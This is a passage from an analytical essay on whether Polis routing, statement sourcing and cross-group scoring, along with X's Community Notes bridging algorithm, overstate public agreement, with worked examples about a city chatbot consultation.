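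A convener also can't easily work out whose votes to adjust. Pew Research Center reports that less educated people are more inclined to agree. Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, withdrew a similar finding from their earlier work after learning that the survey company had recorded the education of 14 people as −3105. After the error was fixed, the most educated respondents seemed the most inclined to agree. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern on the cheap panel but no link with education on the better one.

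Polis's own records contain some evidence of acquiescence, but it is inconclusive. At least a tenth of the participants in Gelauff's data agreed with everything they voted on, but a quarter of all participants cast no more than six votes on their first visit, and someone could easily and sincerely agree with six popular statements in a row. People also took 10.1% longer to vote when they ended up in the minority on a statement, which usually means pressing "disagree" because most statements are popular. This may be because agreeing is the easy default, or because people need longer to think when their opinion is unusual.

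Whatever its size, acquiescence should affect votes on both seed statements and participants' statements. It may raise agreement across the whole pool, but it is unlikely to explain why participants' statements get more agreement than seeds.

### A vote the author never cast

Polis automatically records each author as agreeing with their own statement. This can be wrong, because people sometimes submit statements they don't believe, perhaps to see how others react or because they think an opposing view is missing.

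Gelauff estimated how often this happens by predicting each author's opinion from their earlier votes. Suppose a resident agrees that the chatbot should answer any lawful question, then submits "The chatbot should refuse to discuss medicines". If most people who agreed with the earlier statement rejected the new one, that counts as evidence that the resident would reject it too. The method adds up this evidence from every earlier statement the resident voted on, as long as at least ten people voted on both that statement and the new one.

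It produced a prediction for 6,980 of 14,105 statements. In 1,289 of these (18.5%), it predicted that the author would disagree with a statement Polis had recorded them as supporting.

This probably overstates the number of false votes. Participants disagreed with each other's statements about 17% of the time, and authors surely reject their own statements less often. Many of the 1,289 authors may have held an opinion that was unusual for someone with their voting record, which could be why they added it. As a check, Gelauff applied the method to the next statement by someone else that each author voted on. The predictions were more favourable for the authors' own statements, so the method does detect something, but the difference was small.

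Authors' automatic votes can't explain why participants' statements seem so agreeable, because Gelauff left them out of those figures. They do affect the results a convener sees. If five of nine other voters agree with a statement, the author's vote raises agreement from 56% to 60%. If 43 of 78 agree, it adds only about half a percentage point. The author's vote affects the consensus score most when it is the only vote, raising the score from 0.25 to 0.33 in a conversation with two groups.

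### The same people, two headlines

A mild skew in the pool can noticeably change how united a city looks. Take one population and give it 100 statements to vote on, which win majority agreement at the rates Gelauff found:

| Pool of 100 statements | With majority agreement | Without |
|---|---|---|
| All opening seeds | 70 | 30 |
| Half seeds, half participants' statements | 77 | 23 |
| 18 seeds and 82 participants' statements | 82 | 18 |
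| All participants' statements | 84 | 16 |

The third row has roughly the mix of a typical finished conversation. In every row, the council could announce that most statements had majority support. But the number of statements without majority support nearly doubles from the last row to the first, although nobody's opinion has changed. A city that lets residents write statements could therefore look more united than one that uses only the council's seed statements, even if residents of both hold the same views.

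The difference can be greater when the headline threshold is higher. If agreement rates in each pool follow a bell curve, with about two-thirds of statements within 15 points of the average, the average would have to be about 65% for participants' statements and 58% for seeds to match Gelauff's figures. Around 16 of 100 participants' statements would then reach 80% agreement, compared with seven of 100 seeds. The curve is an assumption, but it shows why readers can learn little about a town from a count like Bowling Green's, of ideas with at least 80% agreement, unless they know where the ideas came from.

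A skewed mix of statements distorts the consensus list less than it distorts averages and counts, such as "residents agreed on four statements out of five". If 70 of 100 seed statements have majority support, there will usually be enough very popular ones to fill a top ten.

### When people simply agree

The seed statements are not a neutral measure of agreement either. If a convener wrote only pairs of opposing statements, at most half of them could win a majority from consistent voters, even in a city where everyone agreed about everything. Such a pool would understate agreement, just as a pool of platitudes would exaggerate it.

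Participants can also produce an agreeable pool simply by writing what they think. If 80% of residents want the chatbot to keep answers short, 20% want long ones, and both sides are equally likely to write statements, four out of five statements will express the majority's view. A convener who wrote one seed for each side would get one popular statement and one unpopular one. The residents' statements are more agreeable on average than the seeds, but they also more accurately reflect how many people hold each view. That accuracy depends on the writers resembling everyone else, and only 15.8% of the participants in Gelauff's data wrote anything.

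The third premise is therefore right about the skew but doesn't establish that the skew is a distortion. Gelauff's data are observational, and opening seeds may differ from later statements in subject and in who saw them, as well as in who wrote them. The 119 conversations also aren't a random sample of Polis conversations, and one Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of them.

Few of the conversations were about AI. Residents who have driven in their city for years know what they think of its traffic, but many will never have used a city chatbot. They might pass more often on statements about one, or agree more readily with whatever sounds reasonable, so the council shouldn't assume its own pool would show the same pattern.

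## Which statements are shown, and how few votes each receives

In conversations that keep admitting new statements, the median participant votes on only 15% of those available, so vote routing largely determines which statements people see. Only about half of the 43,542 statements in Gelauff's data received at least ten votes from people other than the author, although conveners had rejected many of the rest.

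The fourth premise, that routing favours agreeable statements, is true of the formula, but it is less clear that this makes the reported agreement too high.

### The priority formula

Whenever a participant is ready for another statement, Polis calculates a priority for each one they haven't voted on. A statement with a priority of 4 is twice as likely to come up next as one with a priority of 2. Gelauff takes the formula from the source code:

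priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes on the statement, including passes. The agreement rate, a, is the number of agrees plus 1, divided by S plus 2. Small and colleagues say this factor "boosts consensus". The pass rate, p, is calculated the same way from passes, so 1 − p shrinks towards zero for a statement that most people pass on. E is the statement's extremity, its distance from the centre of the opinion map, and it gives more weight to statements that help to place people on the map.

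The last factor is a bonus for new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten, and approaches 1 as votes accumulate. Polis then squares the product of the factors, which widens the differences between statements' scores. It gives meta-statements a fixed score of 49 instead, so they tend to come up early.

With E set to zero, the formula gives these priorities:

| Votes so far | Priority |
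|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| 5 agrees | 13.5 |
| 5 disagrees | 0.37 |
| 5 passes | 0.010 |
| 10 agrees | 6.4 |
| 10 disagrees | 0.053 |
| 30 agrees | 1.1 |
| 15 agrees, 15 disagrees | 0.30 |
| 30 disagrees | 0.0012 |

After ten votes, the smoothed agreement rate is 11/12 for the statement everyone accepts and 1/12 for the one everyone rejects. The ratio is 11, and squaring it gives the accepted statement 121 times the priority. After thirty votes, the ratio is 31 and the accepted statement has 961 times the priority. Few real statements are unanimous, but one with 24 agrees out of 30 votes still has about 13 times the priority of one with 6 out of 30.

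The consensus score and routing therefore both disadvantage statements that residents agree in rejecting. For example, the score ranks "The chatbot may pass residents' questions on to advertisers" last, and routing stops showing it once the first few residents have rejected it.

### Distance pulls the other way

According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly* page, more divisive statements are more likely to appear. This is also partly right, because a statement's priority rises with its extremity, E. Polis scales the distance up to allow for the imaginary participant having cast only one vote, so values of 1 or 2 are common. A statement with 50% agreement and an extremity of 1.7, which is quite possible, has the same priority as one with 90% agreement and an extremity of 0.5. A statement with 10% agreement would need an extremity of 12.5 to match them, which is hardly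 possible.

The formula therefore promotes divisive statements as long as many people agree with them, which favours the larger group. In the *Polis 2.0* exercise on AI, the groups had 773 and 273 members. Suppose 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one agree with one statement, and these percentages are reversed for a second statement. Overall agreement is 69% for the first and 31% for the second, so at equal distance the first has five times the priority. Routing thus gives more priority to statements that everyone likes, or that the larger group likes, than to those that only the smaller group supports.

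How far distance offsets this depends on how extremity is measured, and the accounts differ. Small and colleagues use an imagined participant who agrees with the statement, while Blair and colleagues report that the source code uses one who disagrees. The choice matters because Polis subtracts the average vote before placing anyone on the map. If agree counts as 1 and disagree as −1, and 90% agree while 10% disagree, the average is 0.8, so an agree vote is 0.2 away from it and a disagree vote is 1.8 away.

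Suppose that statement and one with 10% agreement both have a scaled weight of 1 on the map. The more popular statement then has about 15 times the priority of the other if the imaginary participant agrees, but 441 times if they disagree. The discrepancy may come from a minus sign, because Polis's database stores an agree as −1, as Gelauff notes.

### How a few passes can bury a statement

A pass lowers a statement's priority more than a disagree does, because it raises the pass rate and also lowers the agreement rate. Five passes in a row cut a new statement's priority from 5.1 to 0.010. If the other 49 statements in the council's pool each had a priority of 2, this one would have less than one chance in 9,000 of being shown next, and the whole conversation has only 4,000 votes. Gelauff warns that such a statement may rarely be seen again.

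The first five voters rarely all pass. If 36% of residents would pass on a statement, as with the one about remembering earlier chats, the chance of this is about 0.6%. But it is common for most of the first five to pass. In the earlier example of a chatbot that must work with a screen reader, 45% of residents pass because they know nothing about the subject, so there is a 41% chance that at least three of the first five voters pass. With three passes, the statement's priority falls to a sixth of its starting value, even if the other two voters agree.

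The developers treat passes as a sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant. But The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* page mentions an active discussion about whether people also pass on expert opinion because of its technical language. This is probably a bigger concern when consulting the public about AI than about traffic.

### Votes that are missing for a reason

The Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* page says the software can still find patterns even though many participants won't see many of the statements. That is reasonable if the missing votes are a random sample, because random gaps make an agreement rate less precise but not systematically too high or too low.

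Missing votes can bias a statement's measured agreement when the reason they are missing is related to people's views. Suppose 100 residents arrive in the first week through a parents' newsletter and 100 in the second through a technology forum. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second agree with a statement, true agreement is 60%. A random sample of 50 votes would give about 60%. If 40 of the 50 votes come from the first group and ten from the second, the expected result is 72%, and more votes in the same proportions would not correct the error.

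Small and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to timing and add that early statements collect more votes. Routing adds to the problem, because someone who leaves after six votes has mostly seen high-priority statements, while someone who stays for fifty has also seen many of the others. But a statement has the same priority for everyone at any given moment, so Polis doesn't selectively withhold it from the people most likely to object.

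They also concede that routing undermines their correction for missing votes. The correction moves people who have voted on few statements further from the centre of the map, and it can move them too far if those statements were the most revealing ones. That would exaggerate the division between the groups, not their agreement.

### Does routing raise the agreement rate?

Showing a statement to more people doesn't in itself make them more likely to agree with it. For individual statements, routing can even lower measured agreement. Suppose 60% of people would accept each of two statements, but by luck the first gets nine agrees from its first ten voters and the second gets three. The first now has about six times the priority of the second. If the first then receives 60 more votes and the second receives ten, and 60% of each group agree, the totals are 45 out of 70 and 9 out of 20. The first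 statement's agreement rate has fallen from 90% to 64%, close to the true rate, while the second's has risen from 30% to only 45%. The two rates average 55%, below the true 60%.

Routing therefore gives some protection against statements that rank high by chance, which can otherwise fill a consensus list. Its errors are mostly good statements ranked too low, which may never be shown enough to move up.

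Agreement figures that count votes instead of statements are higher when widely agreed statements receive more votes. If one statement has 80% agreement and another 20%, and the first gets four times as many votes, then 68% of all votes are agrees, even though the average agreement per statement is 50%. Participants also see statements with more agreement than the pool's average, which could influence what they write.

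The effect on counts of popular statements is probably small. In Gelauff's data, leaving out statements that few people saw barely raises the share of statements with more agreement than disagreement.

### The case for uneven routing

Giving every statement the same chance of being shown would not necessarily be fairer. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose a short list of statements that represents everyone when people vote on only a few. In the Uber consultation, participants voted on an average of 10.57 of the 197 statements, or about 5%.

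They use a modest standard of fairness. If the list has room for two statements and half the participants all approve of the same statement, at least one of those participants should approve of something on the list. Suppose half the participants approve only of statement 1, and the other half approve only of statements 2 and 3. All three statements have 50% approval, but a list of 2 and 3 includes nothing that the first half approves of. To detect this, the software needs people who voted on at least two of the three. A pool of 128 statements contains 8,128 pairs, so a rule that ignores earlier votes when choosing which statements to show may take a long time to show people the right pairs.

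For longer lists, Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of voters needed in the worst case can grow at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. They recommend choosing which statements to show based on earlier votes, which reduces the number of voters needed to a much more practical level. One advantage they see in ignoring earlier votes is that no voter can then influence what others see.

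This supports adaptive routing in general, but not Polis's formula, which has no such guarantee. A later study, *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025), also gives some reason not to worry too much about missing votes. It tested ways of choosing eight statements so that as many people as possible approve of at least one. On 18 Polis data sets and 100 synthetic ones, asking voters about 20 statements each on average gave results 85 to 95% as good as complete information. When one answer in ten was also wrong, this fell to 70 to 80%. However, the tests picked voters at random, and the paper leaves the best routing rule as an open problem.

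### What happens when researchers hide votes

Blair and colleagues tested the Polis ranking directly, using the complete votes from the two French elections. They hid some of the votes, recalculated the scores and compared the new ranking with the one from the full data. They ran 20 trials at each observation rate, from 5% to 95% of the votes. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of statements in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal.

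When they hid votes at random, the Polis ranking became noticeably less accurate once the observation rate fell below half. When they instead simulated Polis's routing formula, the correlation turned negative at low rates in both elections, so the ranking was worse than a random order. Their own scores, which average over many ways of dividing voters, stayed fairly stable. They suspect that the Polis score does worse because it relies on a single grouping, which becomes unreliable when votes are scarce. The median observation rate across the Polis data sets in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, is 15.5%.

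An election with 12 candidates is a poor stand-in for a Polis conversation, so this result is less alarming than it looks. At an observation rate of 15.5%, the average voter in the 2007 data would have fewer than two votes. In a conversation with 128 statements, the same rate means about 20 votes each, which is much more information for sorting people into groups.

Blair and colleagues' version of the Polis score excludes people with fewer than seven votes, which may make this worse. If they also applied this rule after hiding votes at random, keeping 15.5% of votes would leave only two or three of the 2,836 voters in 2007 and about 17 of the 2,597 in 2002. The collapse could then be partly due to a threshold designed for much longer lists.

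The Polis score came closer to matching the alternatives on three small data sets, two from a poster competition in San Sebastián and one from a choice of tutorials at a Czech university. It was still worse overall, and in one of the poster data sets it often failed to identify the right winner.

The simulations are a good reason to distrust the exact order of a Polis list based on few votes. They don't show that the list exaggerates agreement, because ranking errors are as likely to place a popular statement too low as an unpopular one too high.

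### Sixteen months of equal odds

From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement equal odds of being shown, so data from that period could be used to measure how routing affects real conversations. A repair plan in Polis's code repository suggests a likely cause. The project was moving its calculations to a new version of the software, much of which an AI agent had translated from the old one. The new version didn't calculate priorities, and when the server finds none, it gives every statement a weight of 1.

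If weighted routing is the main reason participants' statements do so well, they should have done worse during those months. If they kept their lead over the convener's seeds, there must be another explanation, perhaps how conveners choose seeds. Gelauff doesn't make this comparison, and nobody else appears to have published one.

It is hard to tell which conversations the error affected. Polis is open source, so some conveners run their own copies, which they may have updated at different times or not at all. The exported data doesn't record what each participant saw. Researchers could look for conversations in which popular statements stopped attracting extra votes, but they would have to allow for differences in topic and convener between those months and earlier years.

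## Does cross-group agreement favour vague or trivial statements?

The argument's fifth premise concerns the winning statements themselves. The council could find the right groups and show every statement equally often, yet still end up with a list that gives the people building its chatbot nothing to work with. Critics usually call such statements vague, but that word can cover three different faults:

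| Fault | Example | Why it doesn't help the council |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The chatbot should stay neutral on politics | People differ on what it requires, such as whether the chatbot may call a claim about an election false |
| Abstract | The chatbot should reflect the values of our community | It names no action |
| Trivial | The chatbot should give the correct opening hours for city offices | It is clear, but nobody had disputed it |

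A statement can have one fault without the others. For example, "The chatbot should decline medical questions" specifies an action, but residents may disagree about whether asking for directions to a pharmacy counts as a medical question.

Triviality is hard to test because it is easy to define circularly. If a trivial statement is one that nearly everyone accepts, then every statement on a good consensus list is trivial. It is more useful to ask whether the people in charge would have done the same thing without the public's input. "The chatbot should make clear that it is not a person" is trivial if the council always intended this, but not if its supplier planned to give the chatbot a human name and a photograph.

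### Why vague statements might do well

Anyone who accepts a detailed proposal should also accept the general aim behind it, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose 90% of each group agrees that the city should help residents who have no internet access. If 75% of those people would support giving out free tablets, and 60% of the tablets' supporters would pay for them through a higher property tax, about 41% of each group accepts the full proposal. The consensus score falls from 0.81 for the general aim to 0.16 for the full proposal.

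According to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, agreement across groups is typically easier to find on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on specific ones, so ranking by agreement alone may favour anodyne statements. The paper leaves this problem to future work, which it suggests might combine agreement with a measure of concreteness. It doesn't test the claim, and its results only partly support it.

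The project ran from April to July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate online dialogues, and about 120 people then took part in a joint one. Participants answered open questions and voted on one another's answers. The organisers selected answers that had support in every group, and GPT-4 condensed them into short collective statements. Israeli and Palestinian reviewers checked the wording, and participants then voted on all the statements.

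In the separate dialogues, the organisers listed "safety" as a vision that all three groups shared, but this abstract heading covered different statements. The Israeli Jews' statement was about free and safe movement for everyone, while the one from Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza was about equal rights and duties and a sense of security. The paper warns that statements under the same heading aren't necessarily equivalent.

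Ambiguous wording also caused a problem that votes on that wording would not have revealed. The Israeli Jews said, among other things, that they would not accept the other side justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the results, some worried that this would also stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. The group agreed that "justifying" the attack meant calling it morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable.

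The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Participants also ranked the statements on each list. A statement earned 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on, and the organisers averaged the points so that each group counted equally. Here are three statements from each list:

| Statement, in summary | Addressed to | Lowest agreement in any group | Priority score |
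|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | World leaders | 92% | 0.88 |
| Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | World leaders | 94% | 0.29 |
| Recognise both sides' trauma | World leaders | 90% | 0.27 |
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | Residents | 93% | 0.50 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | Residents | 84% | 0.47 |
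| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | Residents | 92% | 0.20 |

The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages was specific and important, and it got about as much agreement as the blander statements. The statement on occupation and settlements had the lowest agreement of the ten, as expected if cross-group agreement favours vague or trivial statements. But participants gave it more than twice the priority they gave the statement on a regional coalition, which had higher agreement. The agreement rates are therefore a poor guide to which statements mattered most to people.

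All the participants were peacebuilders, who may accept concrete compromises that other Israelis and Palestinians would reject. The organisers also published only some of the results, so outsiders can't tell how many concrete proposals failed.

### What Claude wrote for Bowling Green

The most striking examples of vague consensus statements come from a language model. In an experiment that *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* describes, researchers used Bowling Green's 2018 conversation to have Anthropic's model Claude write new statements that were likely to win consensus. Connor sets the six results beside her top ten of the residents' own statements. Some of them cover similar subjects:

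| Subject | Claude's statement, in summary | A popular statement by a resident, in summary | Votes on the resident's statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Roads, parks and transit improve everyone's quality of life | Traffic flow needs to improve, especially on Scottsville Road | 612 agree, 29 disagree |
| Technology | Changes in technology should connect the community, not isolate it | The city's utility company should offer its internet service to homes as well as businesses | 606 agree, 25 disagree |
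| Planning | We should advocate for better urban planning | The city should keep developing downtown and the riverfront for recreation, day and night | 144 agree, 3 disagree |

Another of Claude's statements ends with "Compromise and understanding can go a long way", which no council could put into effect. Connor points out that Claude mostly wrote about what "we" should do, while the popular statements by residents were about what local government should do. Some less popular statements by residents were also about what "we" should do, but many of these named a specific task, such as planting trees.

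The researchers thought Claude had captured the "typical tone and style" of real consensus statements. Its statements resemble some that conveners write, but don't look much like the residents' favourites. Connor quotes a convener's statement, from a New Zealand conversation on biodiversity, that people should recognise and value indigenous ecosystems.

Claude's instructions probably explain much of the vagueness. Claude wrote the statements from its own earlier summary, which named subjects of general agreement, such as traffic and urban planning, but not what people had agreed about them. The version of Claude in this experiment could also read only a small part of the conversation at a time. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a current model would write given every statement and vote.

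The comparison is also uneven, because the residents' ten statements were the most popular of several hundred, while the researchers never asked residents to vote on Claude's six. Nobody appears to have done so since. Residents might have accepted Claude's statements almost unanimously or, as Connor suggests, dismissed them as clichés. The researchers could have estimated the result with a language model, since they found that one's predictions of participants' votes were very well calibrated, but they strongly oppose replacing participants with simulations.

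*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that discovers agreement among people's own statements from AI that generates consensus statements. Claude's six statements are a reason for caution about having a model generate consensus statements. They aren't evidence that ranking favours vagueness, because specific complaints ranked highest when Connor ranked the residents' own statements. Her ranking ignores passes and opinion groups, but no more than 29 people disagreed with any of the ten statements, so no sizeable group can have rejected any of them.

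### What students wrote to win support

A newer experiment comes closer to testing whether vagueness wins support. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. (This Agora is a teaching tool, unrelated to the Polis alternative of the same name.) A language model used interviews with 90 people to predict how strongly each would support a policy. The students could revise their policies as often as they liked, and those whose policies had the most predicted support won $50.

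Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while others saw only the predicted levels of support. Both groups raised average support from about 50% to between 70 and 75%. But those who saw only the numbers wrote policies that scored lower for quality, which combined specificity, justification and acknowledgement of other views. One of these students described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning".

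This shows that people chasing approval may try vagueness, but not that it works. The gap in quality came mainly from how well the students acknowledged other views. Specificity was almost the same, at 1.57 out of 3 for students who saw only the numbers and 1.68 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On this scale, 1 means a general direction and 2 means the policy sets a specific term, such as an amount. The support was also only predicted by a model, which was right 82% of the time when Ravi and colleagues checked it against positions the interviewees had already stated.

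### Measuring ambiguity by how people apply a rule

The best evidence against the idea that cross-group agreement favours vague statements comes from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. The paper's hypothesis was that ambiguous statements would do well across groups, because people can agree on the words now and argue about particular cases later. To test this, the paper introduces a measure called DELTA, which depends on how people apply a text rather than how vague it sounds.

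Each rater reads a rule and a case, then says whether the rule permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers "permits" and "doesn't prohibit" counts as 1, and one who answers "prohibits" and "doesn't permit" counts as 0. Anyone who gives the same answer to both questions counts as 1/2. If x is the average over all raters, their disagreement about the case is:

4 × x × (1 − x)

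This is 0 when all raters clearly agree and 1 when they split evenly. The DELTA score is the average over all cases.

Suppose four residents apply two possible rules for the council's chatbot to three questions that people might ask it:

| Question to the chatbot | "Decline medical questions" | "Never recommend a dose of medicine" |
|---|---|---|
| How much ibuprofen can I take? | 0 of 4 say it may answer: 0 | 0 of 4 say it may answer: 0 |
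| Which pharmacy is open tonight? | 3 of 4 say it may answer: 0.75 | 4 of 4 say it may answer: 0 |
| Do I need a vaccination to visit Brazil? | 2 of 4 say it may answer: 1 | 4 of 4 say it may answer: 0 |
| DELTA score | 0.58 | 0 |

The residents may like or dislike either rule. DELTA measures only whether they agree about what it requires.

This takes so many judgments that the researchers mostly used language models instead of people. GPT-5 invented the cases and 30 imaginary stakeholders with differing interests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered for each stakeholder. To check the method, the researchers also had people apply 20 university speech policies to 20 real incidents. The policies ranged from precise legal tests to "The university affirms its commitment to truth". Thirty Americans applied each policy, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

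The rankings from simulated and human raters had only a moderate correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that they put the policies in the same order. This was still much better than the result of asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was.

The researchers then scored statements from the Uber consultation and from three Polis conversations from Austria's climate assembly, on energy, housing, and production and consumption. They compared each statement's ambiguity with its agreement rate in the less supportive of two opinion groups. Ambiguity had no stable positive correlation with agreement in any conversation. The correlation stayed around zero for Uber and for production and consumption. In the energy conversation, more ambiguous statements got somewhat less agreement, with a correlation between −0.14 and −0.30 over a range of minimum participation levels.

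The agreement rates left out passes. If people tend to pass on statements they find unclear, this should have raised the rates for ambiguous statements. Polis's own score counts a pass against a statement, so ambiguous statements would probably do even worse under it.

The study could still have missed a modest advantage for ambiguity. If the true correlation between ambiguity and support were 0.4, and the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human judgments and random errors, the expected result would be a correlation of only about 0.19 (0.4 × 0.48). Chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to 0.25 in either direction with the 63 Uber statements, and up to 0.17 with the 133 energy statements. The study could have missed an advantage of this size in one conversation, but is less likely to have missed it in all four.

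It is also uncertain how well the method works on these conversations. The human check used American policies written in English, but the Polis statements were machine translations from Chinese and German. Moderation had already removed about half of the original statements, perhaps including some of the most confusing ones.

### Fewer people strongly agree

The same paper examines how strongly people agree, using data from a 2023 trial of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements meant to reflect a group's common ground. People from across the UK, in groups of about five, each wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage. The system drafted four statements, the group ranked them and criticised the winner, and the system wrote four revisions. Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale.

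The researchers looked at the winning statements from 203 discussions in which the group started out divided. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more people slightly agreed or were neutral, but the share who disagreed changed only a little. Ambiguous wording therefore didn't win over opponents, and mainly seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic.

If vaguer wording made people agree less strongly, Polis would hardly show it, because everyone who agrees presses the same button. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people strongly agree with a clear statement and another 30 agree less strongly. With a vaguer version, 30 strongly agree, 45 agree less strongly, and five more people than before are neutral and pass. Polis would record a fall in agreement from 80% to 75%, although strong agreement has fallen from 50 people to 30. Vague wording might therefore weaken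 support for the statements on a consensus list without greatly changing which statements are on it.

These data are observational and cover only statements that a group had already preferred to the alternatives. Ambiguous statements may also differ from clear ones in other ways, such as length.

### Clear, popular and cheap

The peacebuilding organisers could be right that bland statements win agreement more easily, even if ambiguous ones don't. The statement about opening hours is trivial, but everyone would apply it the same way, so its DELTA score would be close to zero.

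DELTA doesn't reliably detect abstract statements either. For the Polis data, the simulated raters judged whether a policy proposal was compatible with a statement and whether it contradicted the statement. Almost any proposal is compatible with "The chatbot should benefit the community". If the raters all said so, the statement would count as unambiguous even though it rules out almost nothing. But if they all thought the statement had no bearing on a proposal and answered no to both questions, each would count as 1/2 and the disagreement score would be 1, the highest possible.

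The researchers also removed 27 statements from the Uber data by hand. DELTA needs statements that recommend something, and these only described something, such as the writer's driving licence or the quality of Uber compared with taxis. But plain descriptions may be among the easiest statements to agree on. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) used 4,407 statements to score how far people and models shared common sense. In nearly all cases, the scores rose most when the calculation included only statements of fact or descriptions of physical reality.

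Making a statement more specific can also raise or lower its support. Adding a property tax to the tablet proposal gives people another reason to object. But narrowing "decline medical questions" to "never recommend a dose of medicine" removes reasons to object, because the chatbot can still answer most health questions. If specific wording helps some statements and hurts others, the overall correlation between specificity and support could be near zero even though wording greatly affects support for each statement.

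Bowling Green's most popular statements are mostly clear, but several are requests for things that few residents had reason to oppose. The calls for cheaper cable and internet service leave out who would have to give something up, and residents didn't have to choose between cheaper internet and other things they wanted. The proposal to stop officials voting on projects they are connected to is an exception.

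So the premise looks weak as a claim about ambiguity, but it may be right about statements that cost nobody anything.

### A study that could decide it

Researchers could test this by rating statements separately for vagueness and triviality before a new vote. They might take 200 statements from a finished Polis conversation and have people apply each one to a set of cases to measure its ambiguity. Other people would record whether each statement specifies who should do what. The responsible officials, without seeing any votes, would mark the statements they would have acted on anyway and estimate the cost of carrying out the rest. A new random sample of residents would then vote, with every statement equally likely to appear and the groups fixed in advance.

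Suppose the officials marked 60 of the 200 statements as things they would have done anyway. If being marked had nothing to do with popularity, about three of the 60 would be in the top ten. Eight or more would appear there by chance less than once in 600 tries, so that result would be strong evidence that the ranking favours trivial statements. If only three or four appeared, there would be little support for that idea in that conversation.

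Trivial statements might still be popular for another reason, such as their subject. To test the effect of mentioning a trade-off directly, the researchers could show two versions of the same proposal to random halves of the sample. One half might vote on "The city should keep a phone line for people who can't use the chatbot", and the other half on the same sentence with "even if libraries have to close earlier" added. If the trade-off reduces agreement from 80% to 70%, the researchers would need about 290 voters from each group for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

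Participants should also rank the statements by importance, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did. A proposal that ranks highly and keeps most of its support when it has a price would be much more useful to the council than one that everybody accepts because it requires nothing of them.

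## Community Notes: what a bridging threshold leaves unseen

A Polis report always has a top statement, even if the groups agree on almost nothing. In Community Notes, by contrast, a note has to reach a fixed threshold before X shows it to the public, and about nine in ten never do. If raters agreed on nothing, X would show no notes. But the public sees only the notes that succeed, and these are a poor guide to how much people agree in general.

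### How X scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the feature's original name, predict each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The constant μ is the same for everyone, and i_u is the rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. The rater (f_u) and the note (f_n) each have a position on a single axis, and the product of these positions raises the predicted rating when they are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, is the appeal that the other terms can't explain. X judges the note mainly by this number.

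The software learns all these values from the ratings alone, without any information about party or ideology. It chooses values that predict the ratings well, but penalizes large ones by adding 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each position. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as high, the software attributes support to shared viewpoint wherever possible.

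Suppose that side A consists of raters at position +1 and side B of raters at −1, and that the constant and leniency add up to 0.4 for everyone. With the positions of the raters fixed, four notes would score as follows:

| Note | Helpful ratings from side A | Helpful ratings from side B | Note's position | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated only by side A | 20 of 20 | No ratings | 0.50 | 0.10 |
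| Opposite verdicts | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Uneven support | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Broad support | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0 | 0.50 |

Everyone who rated the top note found it helpful, so its average rating is 1, which is 0.6 above the expected 0.4. The software could attribute this gap to the note's general appeal or to the raters and the note being on the same side. Because of the unequal penalties, it attributes 0.5 to the shared side and only 0.1 to general appeal. The note therefore scores no better than the one that side B unanimously rejected.

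### The bar, and why it moves

Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for displaying a note at an intercept of 0.40. A note at −0.08 or below gets the status "not helpful", and a note in between gets "needs more ratings". Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that the display threshold was still 0.40 in late 2026. To be displayed, a note must also have a position within 0.5 of the centre, and its helpful ratings must outnumber its unhelpful ones by a minimum margin. A successful note waits briefly in a preview state before the public sees it. X recalculates the scores every hour and normally locks a note's status when the note is two weeks old.

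X also runs separate versions of the model for newly added countries, languages other than English and certain topics (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025, *Community Notes*).

The threshold is effectively higher for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the current penalty on intercepts has the same effect as giving every note about nine extra ratings that show no general appeal. This lowers the intercept of the note with uneven support from 0.42 to 0.35. That note would need 144 ratings in the same proportions to reach 0.40, while the note with broad support would need 36.

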